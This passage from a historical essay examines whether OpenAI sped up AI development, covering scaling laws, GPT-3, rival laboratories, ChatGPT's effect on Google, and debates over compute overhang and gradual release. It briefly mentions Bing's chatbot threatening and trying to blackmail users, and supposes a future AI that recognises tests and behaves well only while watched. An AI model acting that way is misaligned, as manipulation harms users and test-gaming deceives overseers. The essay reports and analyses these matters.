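L is the loss, measured with natural logarithms, and C is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is what a machine performing a quadrillion operations per second does in a day. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by about 0.9. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, for which the curve gives a loss of 1.73. A model with a thousand times as much compute should reach 1.24, if the curve still applies at that scale.

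A laboratory could now train a few small models cheaply, extend the curve, and estimate how well a large model would predict text before paying to train it. That made a large model a much less risky investment. The formula doesn't show which abilities a model will have at a given loss, though, and nobody knew how to predict those.

Baidu researchers had published similar curves in 2017, so scaling laws were not entirely OpenAI's discovery. OpenAI's measurements covered a much wider range, and Kaplan and colleagues used them to calculate that a laboratory with ten times the compute should make its model more than five times larger but train it on less than twice as much text. OpenAI also applied its results at a much larger scale than Baidu had.

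### GPT-3

In May 2020, OpenAI published *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, which describes eight models, from one with 125 million parameters in 12 layers to GPT-3, with 175 billion in 96 layers. The researchers trained each model on 300 billion tokens so they could see how performance changed with size. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, so the largest model required 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10²³ operations.

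GPT-3's most surprising ability was learning from examples in its prompt. Given three English words with their French translations, then a fourth English word, GPT-3 would usually supply the French. Its parameters did not change, so it kept nothing between conversations. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), GPT-2 mostly lacked this ability. Across 42 benchmarks, accuracy rose with model size, fastest when the prompt contained several examples. On some tasks GPT-3 beat systems trained on far more examples, though not on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests.

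Many researchers had expected bigger models to bring diminishing returns. Branwen, who took scaling more seriously than most, had thought other companies' models suggested that gains from scale were starting to level off, and that going past 100 billion parameters might be hard to justify. GPT-3 was nearly twice that size, and its performance still followed the scaling trend. Participants in a workshop on GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from more parameters and data, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021). Several expected the trend to continue in much larger models.

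Branwen estimated that the compute to train GPT-3 cost about $5 million. That was a lot for one experiment, but AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, had used about half as much compute. DeepMind could therefore have afforded something close to GPT-3 almost three years before OpenAI built it.

### What the other laboratories had

Publication dates can be misleading because a company may finish a model months before announcing it. The third column of this table gives the latest date by which each model had finished training, and the fourth gives the date of the first detailed paper or technical announcement. Where the two dates are the same, training ended on an earlier, undisclosed date.

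| Model and developer | Parameters | Trained by | Described in |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, OpenAI | 0.117 billion | June 2018 | June 2018 |
| BERT, Google | 0.34 billion | October 2018 | October 2018 |
| GPT-2, OpenAI | 1.5 billion | February 2019 | February 2019 |
| Megatron-LM, Nvidia | 8.3 billion | August 2019 | September 2019 |
| T5, Google | 11 billion | October 2019 | October 2019 |
| Meena, Google | 2.6 billion | January 2020 | January 2020 |
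| Turing-NLG, Microsoft | 17 billion | February 2020 | February 2020 |
| GPT-3, OpenAI | 175 billion | May 2020 | May 2020 |
| Gopher, DeepMind | 280 billion | December 2020 | December 2021 |
| LaMDA, Google | 137 billion | August 2021 | January 2022 |
| Chinchilla, DeepMind | 70 billion | March 2022 | March 2022 |
| PaLM, Google | 540 billion | April 2022 | April 2022 |

Between the releases of GPT-2 and GPT-3, Nvidia, Google and Microsoft each built a larger language model than any OpenAI had published. GPT-3 was ten times the size of the largest of these models.

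Gopher is the most important model for judging OpenAI's lead. DeepMind trained Gopher, which surpassed GPT-3, in November and December 2020, about seven months after OpenAI published GPT-3. The gap between the two training runs was somewhat longer than seven months, since OpenAI had finished GPT-3 before it wrote the paper. The publication dates are a year and a half apart and so overstate how long DeepMind took to pass GPT-3.

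OpenAI's scaling laws helped competitors go faster by showing that spending more would work, but also led them to waste some of the money. Kaplan and colleagues had put too much weight on model size, and for two years laboratories that followed their advice, including OpenAI itself, built models that were too large for the amount of text they used. DeepMind demonstrated the mistake with Chinchilla, which outperformed Gopher with about as much training compute, a quarter of the size and more than four times as much text.

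### How long GPT-3 would have taken without OpenAI

One way to estimate this is to extend the trend among the other companies. The largest model outside OpenAI grew fiftyfold in the 16 months from BERT to Turing-NLG. At that rate, another company would have reached 175 billion parameters about nine and a half months after Turing-NLG, near the end of November 2020. But growth was slowing. Turing-NLG was only twice the size of the largest such model six months earlier, and at that pace another company would have reached 175 billion in the autumn of 2021.

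Even the slower trend may be too optimistic. On October 26, 2020, five months after GPT-3, Branwen noted that nobody had published a comparable model larger than Turing-NLG. Google had described a model with 600 billion parameters, mainly for translation, but that count was misleading because the model used only a small part of its network for each token. OpenAI had also influenced the earlier trend, since Nvidia had copied GPT-2's design.

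Gopher is evidence only of how fast a rich laboratory could move after it had seen GPT-3. Participants in the GPT-3 workshop thought a developer might have six to nine months before others reproduced its results, and Gopher fits that estimate. Copying a result is easier than achieving it first. Branwen quotes the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who wrote that the one atomic secret worth keeping was that a bomb was possible, because a scientist who knows that a problem has an answer is already about halfway to finding it.

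If OpenAI had published GPT-2 and the scaling laws but not GPT-3, somebody would probably have reached GPT-3's scale between the end of 2020 and the end of 2021. Without any of OpenAI's language research, a delay of about two years seems more likely. These are rough guesses about model size only. Another company might have trained a model this large for translation and taken longer to notice that it could learn from examples in its prompt. How much such a delay would affect the arrival of AGI is a separate question.

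### Why DeepMind did not build it first

DeepMind and OpenAI had different theories of how to reach AGI. Branwen describes DeepMind's approach as identifying the brain's abilities one by one, finding an algorithm for each, and then scaling it up. OpenAI's approach was to keep enlarging a simple existing network until new abilities appeared.

Hassabis later gave Mallaby his own reasons, which are consistent with this. He had believed that a machine must act in the world to understand it. A system could process all of Wikipedia and still not know what it is like to pick up a glass. DeepMind's original business plan had called it a mistake to think that language is intelligence expressed. He had also assumed that human behavior was far too varied for the internet to capture, and would have expected a model trained on all of it to fail. Hassabis gave this account after ChatGPT's release, but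 the business plan predates it, and DeepMind's years of work on games and simulated worlds suggest that he believed the plan's claim about language.

*Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, by a former DeepMind employee, blames the company's culture. It points out that GPT-3 didn't solve anything in the way AlphaGo solved Go. There was no score to aim for, and nobody could know in advance how much training would be enough. DeepMind valued papers in leading academic journals, whose reviewers were likely to dismiss such a project as mere engineering. OpenAI put engineers in charge of it, and relatively few of GPT-3's authors had the usual elite academic background. Mallaby, quoted in *Book review*, likewise writes that Sutskever loved OpenAI's respect for engineers.

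Money also mattered. DeepMind could rely on Google's profits, so it didn't need to stake everything on one idea. OpenAI could not have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own kind of research, so it had little to lose by betting on scaling. It also had to show investors results. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary and took $1 billion from Microsoft, which let it pay for larger experiments.

The main objection to these explanations is the case of Google Brain, which had invented the transformer, built BERT, T5 and Meena, and employed people who wanted to go further. Branwen thought it was too concerned with products to spend millions on a speculative project. That may be right, but if so, one persuasive researcher or a change of management could have been enough to get Google to build its own GPT-3.

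Displacement was probably much lower for GPT-3 than for OpenAI's early work. The same researchers would have faced skeptical colleagues at DeepMind and managers with other priorities at Google, and some might not have been hired. This lower displacement is the best evidence that OpenAI made something important happen sooner.

### Whether GPT-3 changed DeepMind's plans

The circumstantial evidence that GPT-3 led DeepMind to build large language models is fairly good, though no public document shows its leaders making that decision because of GPT-3. Fortune (2021) reported that even in December of that year, DeepMind had done far less work on language than OpenAI, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Alibaba or Baidu. Yet within six months of OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, DeepMind had started training Gopher, a larger model. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes Gopher, devotes a section to how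 performance improves with scale, and DeepMind trained the model on 300 billion tokens, the same number OpenAI had used for GPT-3.

Six months is a short time to assemble the data, software and people for such a project, so DeepMind may have begun preparing before May 2020. If so, GPT-2 and the scaling laws could still have prompted this. People also carried ideas between the two laboratories. Geoffrey Irving, one of Gopher's senior authors, had moved from OpenAI to DeepMind in 2019.

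In a 2020 essay, Branwen thought it unlikely that GPT-3 would persuade many organizations to change their research, "much less kick off an 'arms race'." Elsewhere in the essay, he asked whether it would start a race toward models a hundred times larger that learned from video, images and robots as well as text. The answer given in a note from October 2025 is "Roughly, yes." By then there had been many other developments, including ChatGPT, so the race can't be attributed to GPT-3 alone.

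### Yudkowsky's charge

In 2021, during an argument on Twitter about how much respect billionaires deserve, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had "trashed humanity's chances of survival." He said Musk had destroyed a "nascent spirit of cooperation" by making people argue about who would own AI. He added that nobody involved in the launch had ever done anything else of comparable importance. In 2025 he still dated his loss of hope to the day OpenAI launched.

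He explains his reasoning more clearly in remarks that Quotewise reproduces without a date or source. There he calls OpenAI "basically the worst possible way of doing anything" about the danger. He says the founders behaved as if the risk were that a secret elite would get AI, when the real problem was that nobody knew how to build it safely.

This is a more sweeping charge than one about GPT-3. Yudkowsky thinks the launch itself and the ideals behind it did the harm, so in his view OpenAI would be guilty even if its research had failed. His point about the two problems is a good one, and Alexander had said much the same in 2015. His claim about cooperation is weaker. The open letter from Puerto Rico committed nobody to going slowly, and Google, Facebook and Baidu were already competing for researchers. Yudkowsky was at the conference and may have heard private assurances that never became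 public, but he has not described any that a laboratory later broke because of OpenAI. In the Quotewise remarks he also says that OpenAI came out of the conference, but Musk had already tried to keep Google from acquiring DeepMind more than a year earlier.

Several people on the LessWrong forum made a similar objection in discussing his tweet. One doubted that the laboratories would have cooperated over the previous six years if OpenAI had not existed. Another pointed out that countries barely cooperate on nuclear weapons, carbon emissions and vaccines, and thought AI would be harder because it was cheap to develop, gave its owners a great advantage, and changed quickly. The most advanced models are no longer cheap to develop. They need so much hardware that few organizations can build them, which should make an agreement somewhat easier to negotiate and check.

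### Kokotajlo's three channels

One participant asked what OpenAI had done, in concrete terms, to intensify a race. Kokotajlo, who had not yet joined the company, listed three ways in which it had made caution harder:

- It had spread the belief that AI researchers ought to publish everything, including their finished models.
- It had given the world two leading AGI laboratories where there had been one.
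- It had made scaling laws and the GPT method public, which attracted competitors and investors.

On the first point, a supporter of open models replied that OpenAI now published little except marketing. OpenAI was indeed selling access to GPT-3 and keeping its parameters secret. Kokotajlo answered that the damage was done, because other people had taken up the cause. By then a volunteer group called EleutherAI had released GPT-J, a much smaller model in the style of GPT-3, for anyone to download. But Kokotajlo wasn't sure that openness was bad overall, and free models might even discourage investment by reducing profits.

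Another participant argued that openness could calm a race, because a laboratory that knows its rivals' position can stop and work on alignment. The participant's precedent was the inspections that the United States and Russia had relied on to reduce their nuclear arsenals. This is a reasonable argument for laboratories telling each other what they are doing, but a poor one for telling everyone, since publication also brings in new competitors who would have to join any agreement.

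The usual answer to the second point is that more laboratories were coming anyway. Kokotajlo partly agreed, writing that others would plausibly have appeared before the critical period. A skeptic went further and described AI as an out-of-control race in which nobody knew all the competitors. The skeptic also asked why announcing GPT-3 was worse than announcing AlphaGo. The table of models gives the skeptic some support, because Nvidia and Microsoft were building large language models before GPT-3. However, neither company existed to build AGI, and Microsoft was already OpenAI's main investor. Excusing OpenAI by pointing to later laboratories is also partly circular, because former OpenAI employees founded one of them, Anthropic, in 2021.

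The third point is the strongest, and it doesn't depend on cooperation having been lost. Kokotajlo conceded that somebody would eventually have made the same discoveries, but said that OpenAI "made it happen faster." The dates of the other models suggest that OpenAI did speed up these discoveries, probably by a year or two, though the implications are less clear.

### Less time, or more warning

One commenter in the discussion imagined DeepMind discovering GPT-3 first. If scaling up a language model far enough produces AGI, and a lab much richer than OpenAI is the first to find out, that lab can scale up the model very quickly. People would then have less time between learning what AGI would look like and having to deal with it. By this reasoning, OpenAI would have given everyone an early warning by trying the idea when it could barely afford to.

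This argument is about compute overhang, the buildup of hardware that AI could use but doesn't yet, which makes progress faster and more sudden when the start is delayed. Branwen thought the overhang was large in 2020 because GPT-3 had cost so little by the standards of governments and big companies. If DeepMind had discovered scaling in 2022 and immediately used a hundred times as much compute as OpenAI used for GPT-3, the scaling law implies that its first large model would have had a loss about 20 percent lower than GPT-3's, and people would not have had GPT-3 to prepare them for it.

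DeepMind's and Google's actual training runs make such a leap look less likely. DeepMind's Gopher used only about 1.6 times as much compute as GPT-3, and Google's PaLM, two years after GPT-3, used about eight times as much. Both companies could afford far larger runs, but large runs are difficult to engineer, and managers want to see results before they approve the next one. If DeepMind had discovered scaling late, it would probably have moved in steps too, though perhaps larger ones.

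GPT-3's early warning reached everyone, giving alignment researchers a realistic system to study and companies a reason to invest. Whether the extra years of warning justified starting the race earlier depends on how people used those years.

In his 2025 account, reported by Windows Central, Kokotajlo puts more weight on DeepMind's lost chance to finish first and then go slowly than he did in his 2021 list. The history of language models supports this only in part. DeepMind was not leading in the research that turned out to matter most, and it might have spent years more on games and simulated worlds. But the laboratory closest to OpenAI was Google Brain, which had the same owner as DeepMind. Without OpenAI, Google as a whole would probably have held a comfortable lead in language models in 2020, and its management would have decided whether to use that lead for safety.

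## ChatGPT, Google's response and the case for going faster (2022 to 2023)

By the autumn of 2022, Google had a capable chatbot that the public could not use. It ran on LaMDA, a language model trained for conversation, and became famous that year when a Google engineer concluded it was sentient. According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic had also trained a chatbot, the first version of Claude, in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it.

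Hassabis was also urging caution. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military*, Perrigo (2025) recalls a Time interview that November in which Hassabis said, "I would advocate not moving fast and breaking things." He compared some people in his field to experimenters who "don't realize they're holding dangerous material."

A few weeks later, on November 30, OpenAI put ChatGPT on a web page where anyone could talk to it for free. ChatGPT used an improved version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People ranked several replies to the same prompt, and OpenAI trained another neural network to predict their rankings. OpenAI then used PPO, its algorithm from 2017, to adjust the language model until its replies scored well on that second network. Most of the model's knowledge came from predicting text, but RLHF made it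 much better at doing what people asked.

Alignment researchers had helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as a way to make AI follow human wishes. Because RLHF also makes AI easier to sell, people who work on AI safety still debate whether it was safety research. Anthropic thinks it was. If so, safety research helped create ChatGPT, which intensified the competition.

### From "code red" to Google DeepMind

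At first Google's executives defended their caution. On December 5, James Manyika, a senior vice president, told a conference that AI came with "an extraordinary range of risks and challenges" (Robison, 2022). When employees asked at a staff meeting that month whether Google was losing ground, executives answered that releasing models such as LaMDA too quickly could damage the company's reputation, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

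Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, SiliconANGLE's *Report says Google is panicking over threat posed by OpenAI’s chatbot* (December 22, 2022) summarized a New York Times report that Google regarded ChatGPT as a "code red" threat to its search engine and was greatly expanding its efforts to catch up.

In January 2023 Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI. On February 7, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, appeared with Altman to present a version of the Bing search engine with a chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Google unveiled its own chatbot, Bard, the same week. Bard made a factual error in a promotional video, and Google's parent company lost more than $100 billion in market value (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). Investors sold the stock because Google seemed to be behind, although it still had about 93 percent of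 the search market and Bing had just over 3 percent.

Google then hurried to add AI to its products. The Decoder, citing Bloomberg, wrote that managers wanted to add generative AI, which produces text or images, within a few months to every major service with more than a billion users. The New York Times had reported plans for more than 20 AI products that year. In late March, Google opened Bard to the public.

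In April 2023, Google merged Google Brain with DeepMind to form Google DeepMind and put Hassabis in charge. According to Fortune (2026), the rise of competitors such as ChatGPT sparked the reorganization. The merger left one fewer leading laboratory, but it did little to make it easier to agree to slow down, because Google already owned both. It had a greater effect on DeepMind's independence. Hassabis had spent years on games and science, and he was now responsible for Google's consumer AI as well.

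### Whether OpenAI pushed Google

Nadella wanted credit for Google's reaction. He called Google the "800-pound gorilla" of search and told The Verge, "I want people to know that we made them dance." By the end of the year he described this as "exuberance," according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023). Google had clearly reacted, even though Bing had taken little of its business.

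Pichai was more guarded. In Hard Fork's *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI, Bard and ChatGPT* (2023), a podcast interview from the end of March, he joked that Nadella had chosen his words so that interviewers would repeat them. "I did not issue a code red," he said, though he allowed that others at Google might have sent emails saying there was one. He also said he was "definitely asking teams to move with urgency," so his denial was mostly about the label. One host pointed out that when asked to name Google's competitors the previous September, Pichai had listed several large companies but not OpenAI. Pichai replied that Google had followed GPT-2 and GPT-3 closely and knew how good the team was, but that the public's enthusiasm had surprised him.

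Hassabis was blunter, saying "This is war" when ChatGPT came out, according to Fortune (2026). The remark is much better evidence of fear at DeepMind than anything from OpenAI's first three years, when his colleagues looked down on OpenAI's work.

It is harder to say what Google would have done if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT. NDTV's *We Were Working On Chatbot Too* quotes Pichai as saying in October 2025 that "we would have probably launched our chatbot maybe a few months down the line." He said Google's version still had many problems and would have been risky to release. He also claimed ChatGPT had excited him because it showed that "the window had shifted," meaning people would now accept an imperfect chatbot.

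Pichai had an interest in making the delay sound short, since a long one would make him look slow. His explanation also suggests that the delay might have been longer than he made it sound. If Google was waiting until people would forgive a chatbot's mistakes, someone else had to release one first to find out that they would. As Arrow's point about monopolists suggests, Google also had a business reason to wait, because a chatbot that answers questions directly could reduce searches. Hassabis has since drawn the opposite lesson, telling Fortune, "If we don't disrupt ourselves, someone else will."

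Anthropic's decision to release Claude shows how one release can lead to another. Anthropic had held Claude back to avoid demonstrating new abilities, and once ChatGPT had demonstrated similar ones, waiting achieved less. By March 2023 it had begun to make Claude available because, it said, the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. A company can reason this way without fear of losing, but Anthropic's restraint still depended on what other companies released, so OpenAI's launch weakened that restraint.

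### Faster release and faster research

ChatGPT clearly made companies release AI sooner. That does not necessarily mean it also sped up research, which matters more for the date of AGI. A company can release a finished model six months early without having learned anything sooner.

Google first responded mainly by releasing old research faster. It had trained LaMDA by August 2021, and the first public version of Bard ran on a small version of it that was cheap to run. Pichai compared this to entering "a souped-up Civic" in a race against more powerful cars. He said Google was deliberately holding back its more capable models until it was sure it could handle them, though he expected to upgrade Bard within days. Google had also created a "green lane" to approve AI products faster. Pichai insisted that this cut bureaucracy without weakening safety checks, but outsiders had no way to confirm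 this.

The effect on research came through money and reorganization. Bove puts Microsoft's investment in OpenAI at about $3 billion between 2019 and the end of 2022. The January 2023 deal was for $10 billion, more than three times that total. ChatGPT probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because the companies announced the deal less than two months after the launch, and negotiations over so much money usually take longer. But Hassabis said in 2024 that ChatGPT had led to short-term hype, and Axios' *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis sees "watershed moment" for AI* (2024) describes a "frenzy" among investors.

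Google also changed its research by merging its laboratories, which let the two teams pool their researchers and computers to train one large model. Pichai lists the merger and the start of the Gemini series of models among the ways Google accelerated its work after ChatGPT. Large language models had been one of DeepMind's many projects before the merger, and afterward they were the center of Google's plans.

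### The path Hassabis would have preferred

Hassabis has since said several times that he would have liked AI to develop more slowly. In 2025 he told The Guardian that if he'd had his way, AI would have stayed in the laboratory for longer and researchers would have "done more things like AlphaFold, maybe cured cancer or something like that." AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, won him a share of a Nobel Prize. He also said in the interview that laboratories had systems comparable to ChatGPT before OpenAI released it, according to Crouse (2025), in *Google's Hassabis*.

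He explained the idea at more length in April 2026 on Huge Conversations, Cleo Abram's interview program. In his ideal world, the best scientists would work together on the last stages of AGI, somewhat as physicists from many countries do at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, and would make sure they understood each step before taking the next. He thought this might take "maybe a decade or even two decades longer." In the meantime, people could benefit from programs like AlphaFold that each do one valuable task. Instead, he said, everyone is "locked into" a "ferocious commercial pressure race," with competition between the United States and China on top of it. Stanford GSB (2026) reported that in June he told an audience at Stanford he worried about a "race to the bottom" among the leading laboratories.

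These remarks support the acceleration argument, since they come from the person whose plans OpenAI was founded to oppose. But his figure of ten or twenty years compares today's competition with worldwide scientific cooperation, which OpenAI's absence would not have produced, so it isn't an estimate of OpenAI's effect. Hassabis also attributes part of the change to a technical surprise. He had expected AI to need one to three more breakthroughs to master language, but transformers and some reinforcement learning turned out to be enough, which any company might have discovered.

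He also listed benefits of the path AI took. The public can use systems only three to six months behind those in the laboratories, so people can get used to AI gradually instead of meeting AGI all at once. Millions of users also find faults a company's own testers miss. OpenAI had made almost the same case for itself three years earlier.

### OpenAI's defense of gradual release

OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond* in February 2023, between the launches of Bing's chatbot and GPT-4. Its central claim was that "a gradual transition to a world with AGI is better than a sudden one." OpenAI argued that releasing a series of increasingly powerful systems would let people experience the benefits and harms, governments write rules, and developers correct mistakes while the stakes were still low. Developers who built AGI in secret would have "one shot to get it right."

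OpenAI added that its best safety work had come from its most capable models, so it could not sensibly do safety research first and capability research afterward. It also thought that a slow takeoff would be easier to make safe, and that the leading laboratories might have to coordinate to slow down at critical moments and, at some point, limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. OpenAI promised to change its plans significantly if releases began to do more harm than good, for instance by "accelerating an unsafe race."

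Some of this is persuasive. Before ChatGPT, few legislators or members of the public had experience with a capable language model, and written warnings were a poor substitute. But the argument concerns how to release systems, not how quickly to develop them. In *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, Alexander pointed out that a company that really wanted society to adapt would release one system, then wait to release the next until people had adjusted and alignment researchers had learned what they could. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November, helped Microsoft launch its chatbot in February, and was planning to announce GPT-4 soon. He wrote that nobody believed society had even partly adapted to any of them.

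The benefit also depends on whether lessons from weak systems apply to strong ones. A company can learn from ChatGPT how people use chatbots to cheat on homework, but it may learn little about a system that can recognize a test and behave well until it ends. OpenAI later said it no longer expected AGI to arrive in one dramatic leap and now regarded progress as continuous, according to The Decoder. If progress is continuous, lessons from one system are more likely to apply to the next.

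### Using up time

Alexander compared OpenAI to an oil company that promises to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat, and keeps drilling until then. He saw a possible defense of OpenAI, which is that every fraction of a degree of warming does some harm, whereas AI may be harmless until it reaches some level of ability. GPT-3 hurt nobody, so it might seem fine to keep building chatbots and worry later.

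People who fear AI reply that harmless chatbots still "burn timeline," or use up the time left to prepare. In Alexander's example, the Metaculus forecast moved from 2043 to 2031, so alignment researchers lost twelve of their twenty years before any system had done serious damage.

OpenAI had not explained why it was moving so fast, so Alexander reconstructed three arguments from debates he had heard. He said he was guessing at OpenAI's reasoning. All three hold that going faster now buys a smaller amount of more useful time later, and he thought they would work only if:

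- going faster really does produce the extra time later
- a little time later is worth a lot of time now
- everyone involved does their part when that time comes

His figures can show how demanding the second condition is. Suppose researchers would have nearly dangerous systems to study for only the last of the slow path's twenty years, but for the last three of the fast path's eight. The fast path would give them two more of these late years but fourteen fewer early ones (five instead of nineteen), so the trade is worthwhile only if a late year is worth more than seven early ones. It conceivably could be, since a researcher in 1975 could have learned almost nothing about today's AI. But alignment researchers told Alexander in 2023 that existing systems already gave them all the work they could handle. One said that the case for speed had made sense five years earlier, when there was almost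 nothing worth experimenting on, but no longer did.

### Saving a lead for later

One argument for going faster is that the leaders should save their lead until the end, when alignment researchers have nearly dangerous systems to study. It assumes that "the good people," usually the ones making the argument, are ahead and can stay ahead by continuing at full speed.

Alexander doubted that anyone could keep such a lead. DeepMind had thought it was building one, but OpenAI caught up. OpenAI's lead in language models had lasted only months before Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable models. After OpenAI introduced DALL-E, which makes images from written descriptions, little-known start-ups produced rivals within a few months. He thought this work had moved everyone forward together and used up time without giving anyone a commanding lead.

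Later events bear him out. In December 2025 Altman declared a "code red" of his own because of the progress of Google's Gemini (Goldman, 2025, *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges*). Within three years, Google had gone from reacting to ChatGPT to threatening OpenAI's position. OpenAI therefore had little lead left to use for safety work, and it had not paused to do that work while it was further ahead.

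The argument also requires a company to become cautious just when its technology is most valuable. The company might instead use its lead to sell products. OpenAI promises in its charter to stop competing with a careful rival that is close to AGI, but Alexander noted that nobody had settled who would judge how close or how careful the rival was.

### Avoiding a compute overhang

Another argument is that doing AI research now makes later progress slower and easier to see. Alexander imagined an AI with an IQ of 200, which people could probably control, and another with an IQ of 1,000, which they might not be able to control. Alignment researchers would want as much time as possible between the two, so they could study the weaker AI's dangerous tendencies and perhaps use it to help with their research.

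If researchers have already found the easy improvements to their algorithms, the weaker AI can become much more capable only with more hardware, which is expensive, slow to build and hard to hide. If researchers have held back, many easy improvements remain, and the weaker AI might find them and improve itself rapidly on the machines it already has. A compute overhang creates a similar danger. In the original text of its February 2023 post, OpenAI said many of its staff thought the safest course was for AGI to arrive soon and takeoff to be slow, partly because starting early leaves less of a compute overhang.

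Suppose, with invented numbers, that the hardware a company can afford for one model doubles every two years, from 4 units in 2024 to 32 units in 2030. A weaker AI needs 4 units and a stronger one needs 32. If researchers find the right algorithms in 2024, they can build the weaker AI immediately but can't build the stronger one until 2030. If they find the algorithms in 2030, they can build both that year. Finding the algorithms early therefore gives six years of warning without making the stronger AI arrive any sooner.

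Now suppose that the weaker AI impresses investors so much that they pay for 32 units by 2025. The stronger AI then arrives in 2025 instead of 2030, and people get one year of warning instead of six. The overhang argument works only if the supply of hardware grows at the same pace whatever AI researchers achieve. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI*, an essay that examines the argument's assumptions, lists a sudden increase in funding for compute among the things that could undermine the argument.

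OpenAI helped cause such an increase. ChatGPT attracted investors to the whole industry, and in January 2025 OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend $500 billion on data centers over four years, fifty times Microsoft's investment of January 2023. Less than two years earlier, OpenAI had suggested that laboratories might have to limit the growth of compute. A company relying on scarce hardware to keep takeoff slow would not try to make hardware plentiful as fast as possible.

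OpenAI could answer that hardware in constant use is not an overhang, and that progress would still be gradual because data centers are visible and take years to build. It could also say that Google would build them anyway. These are fair points about the danger of a sudden jump, but they don't recover the extra years an early start was supposed to provide, which depended on hardware arriving slowly. The argument for going faster was stronger in 2020, when OpenAI was testing large models on a small budget, than after its success had brought it a large one.

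The overhang argument raises a real difficulty for anyone who wants to pause AI development. If governments banned large training runs for five years but chipmakers kept working, developers would have far more hardware when the ban ended, and progress could then be abrupt. A pause would be safer if it also limited the production of AI chips.

### Getting an early warning

The last of the three arguments is that people will not take AI seriously until it does something frightening. Alexander's example was a drone that kills a few people. If that happened five years before AI became dangerous to everyone, rather than five months, governments would have time to respond and more talented people might go into alignment research. By going faster now, developers might lengthen the time between such an incident and the wider danger.

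The first test was discouraging. In February 2023, Bing's chatbot threatened some users and tried to blackmail them, but people mostly laughed because nobody was hurt. Alexander also doubted that governments would respond well to a worse incident, since they might ignore it or make matters worse. He wrote that OpenAI had done everything to challenge others to a race "short of shooting a gun and waving a checkered flag."

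Andrew Critch, an AI safety researcher who had worked at MIRI and was the first full-time employee of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, judged OpenAI a "net-positive influence" on existential risk from AI, even compared with a world in which it did not exist (Critch 2023, *My May 2023 priorities for AI x-safety*). His main reason was that its products had already helped the public discuss AI in concrete terms, because they were useful enough for people to care about and fallible enough to show what could go wrong. He also praised OpenAI's testimony to Congress and worried that singling it out for blame would teach other companies to say less.

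Critch put humanity's chance of surviving the next 50 years at about 20 percent, and at less than 10 percent without a major international effort to regulate AI. If these estimates are right, public understanding of AI is extremely valuable, because governments are unlikely to make such an effort for voters who have never seen the technology. Critch also wanted regulators to ban Microsoft from training large models because he considered its releases reckless. One reader pointed out that Microsoft could release its chatbot only because OpenAI had chosen it as a partner.

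Other readers replied that the good effects of ChatGPT might have come without OpenAI, because somebody would eventually have released an impressive chatbot and alarmed the public then. If OpenAI brought the alarm forward from 2024 to 2022, and AGI from 2037 to 2035, people would still have thirteen years between the two, but alignment researchers would have lost two years of work before the alarm. Critch would be right only if OpenAI brought the alarm forward by more than it did AGI, or made the public more alarmed.

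ChatGPT may have drawn more attention to AI progress. One of the same readers guessed that Google had been only about six months from a release of its own, but thought that the quick succession of ChatGPT, Bing and GPT-4 had startled people who might not have noticed slower progress. A cautious Google might have added AI to its products gradually. Critics call the same quick succession a race, so in this case the benefit of alerting people and the harm of racing had the same cause.

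In March 2023 more than 1,000 people, including Musk and some employees of Google and DeepMind, signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asking laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Critch was an early signer. Hard Fork's hosts asked Pichai why he could not email his engineers and tell them to take a break, and he asked what would happen if other companies carried on. He welcomed the spirit of the letter but saw "no way to do this effectively without getting governments involved." Google merged its two laboratories in April.

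## The laboratories that followed, and what the founders say now (2021 to 2026)

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and others founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024 and Thinking Machines Lab in 2025. Musk signed the March 2023 letter asking laboratories to pause, then launched his own laboratory, xAI, that July. In November 2026 the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked a model from Anthropic first and one from OpenAI second, so the two leading developers were the laboratory Altman proposed to Musk in 2015 and one founded by its former employees.

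The newer laboratories make it harder to agree to slow down, but they count as effects of OpenAI's founding only if nobody would have started something similar without it.

### Anthropic

Anthropic's seven founders left OpenAI around the end of 2020. They included Dario Amodei, who had been in charge of OpenAI's research, and his sister Daniela; Kaplan and McCandlish, who had measured the scaling laws; and Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper. Karen Hao (2026), in an article for the Japanese magazine Toyo Keizai, attributes Dario Amodei's departure to a deep conflict with Altman over the safety of superintelligent AI. Musk says the group did not trust Altman and would still be at OpenAI if they had, according to a Japanese transcript of his interview with The Economist published by futurexlab (2026). Both accounts can be true, since people who think a technology might be catastrophic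 will care whether they can trust the person in charge of it.

OpenAI's founders had reasoned about Google in much the same way. They thought AGI was coming, did not trust the leading laboratory with it, and started their own. But Anthropic's founders worried more about carelessness than about concentrated power, so they needed either to build AGI first or to persuade their rivals to be careful too.

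Amodei has put much of his hope in a form of persuasion he calls a "race to the top," in which companies copy a careful rival's practices so as not to look worse. There is some evidence that this happens. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy that required stronger safety measures for more capable models, and within eight months OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies. Governments were also asking for such policies at the time, so Anthropic's example was not the only influence.

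### xAI

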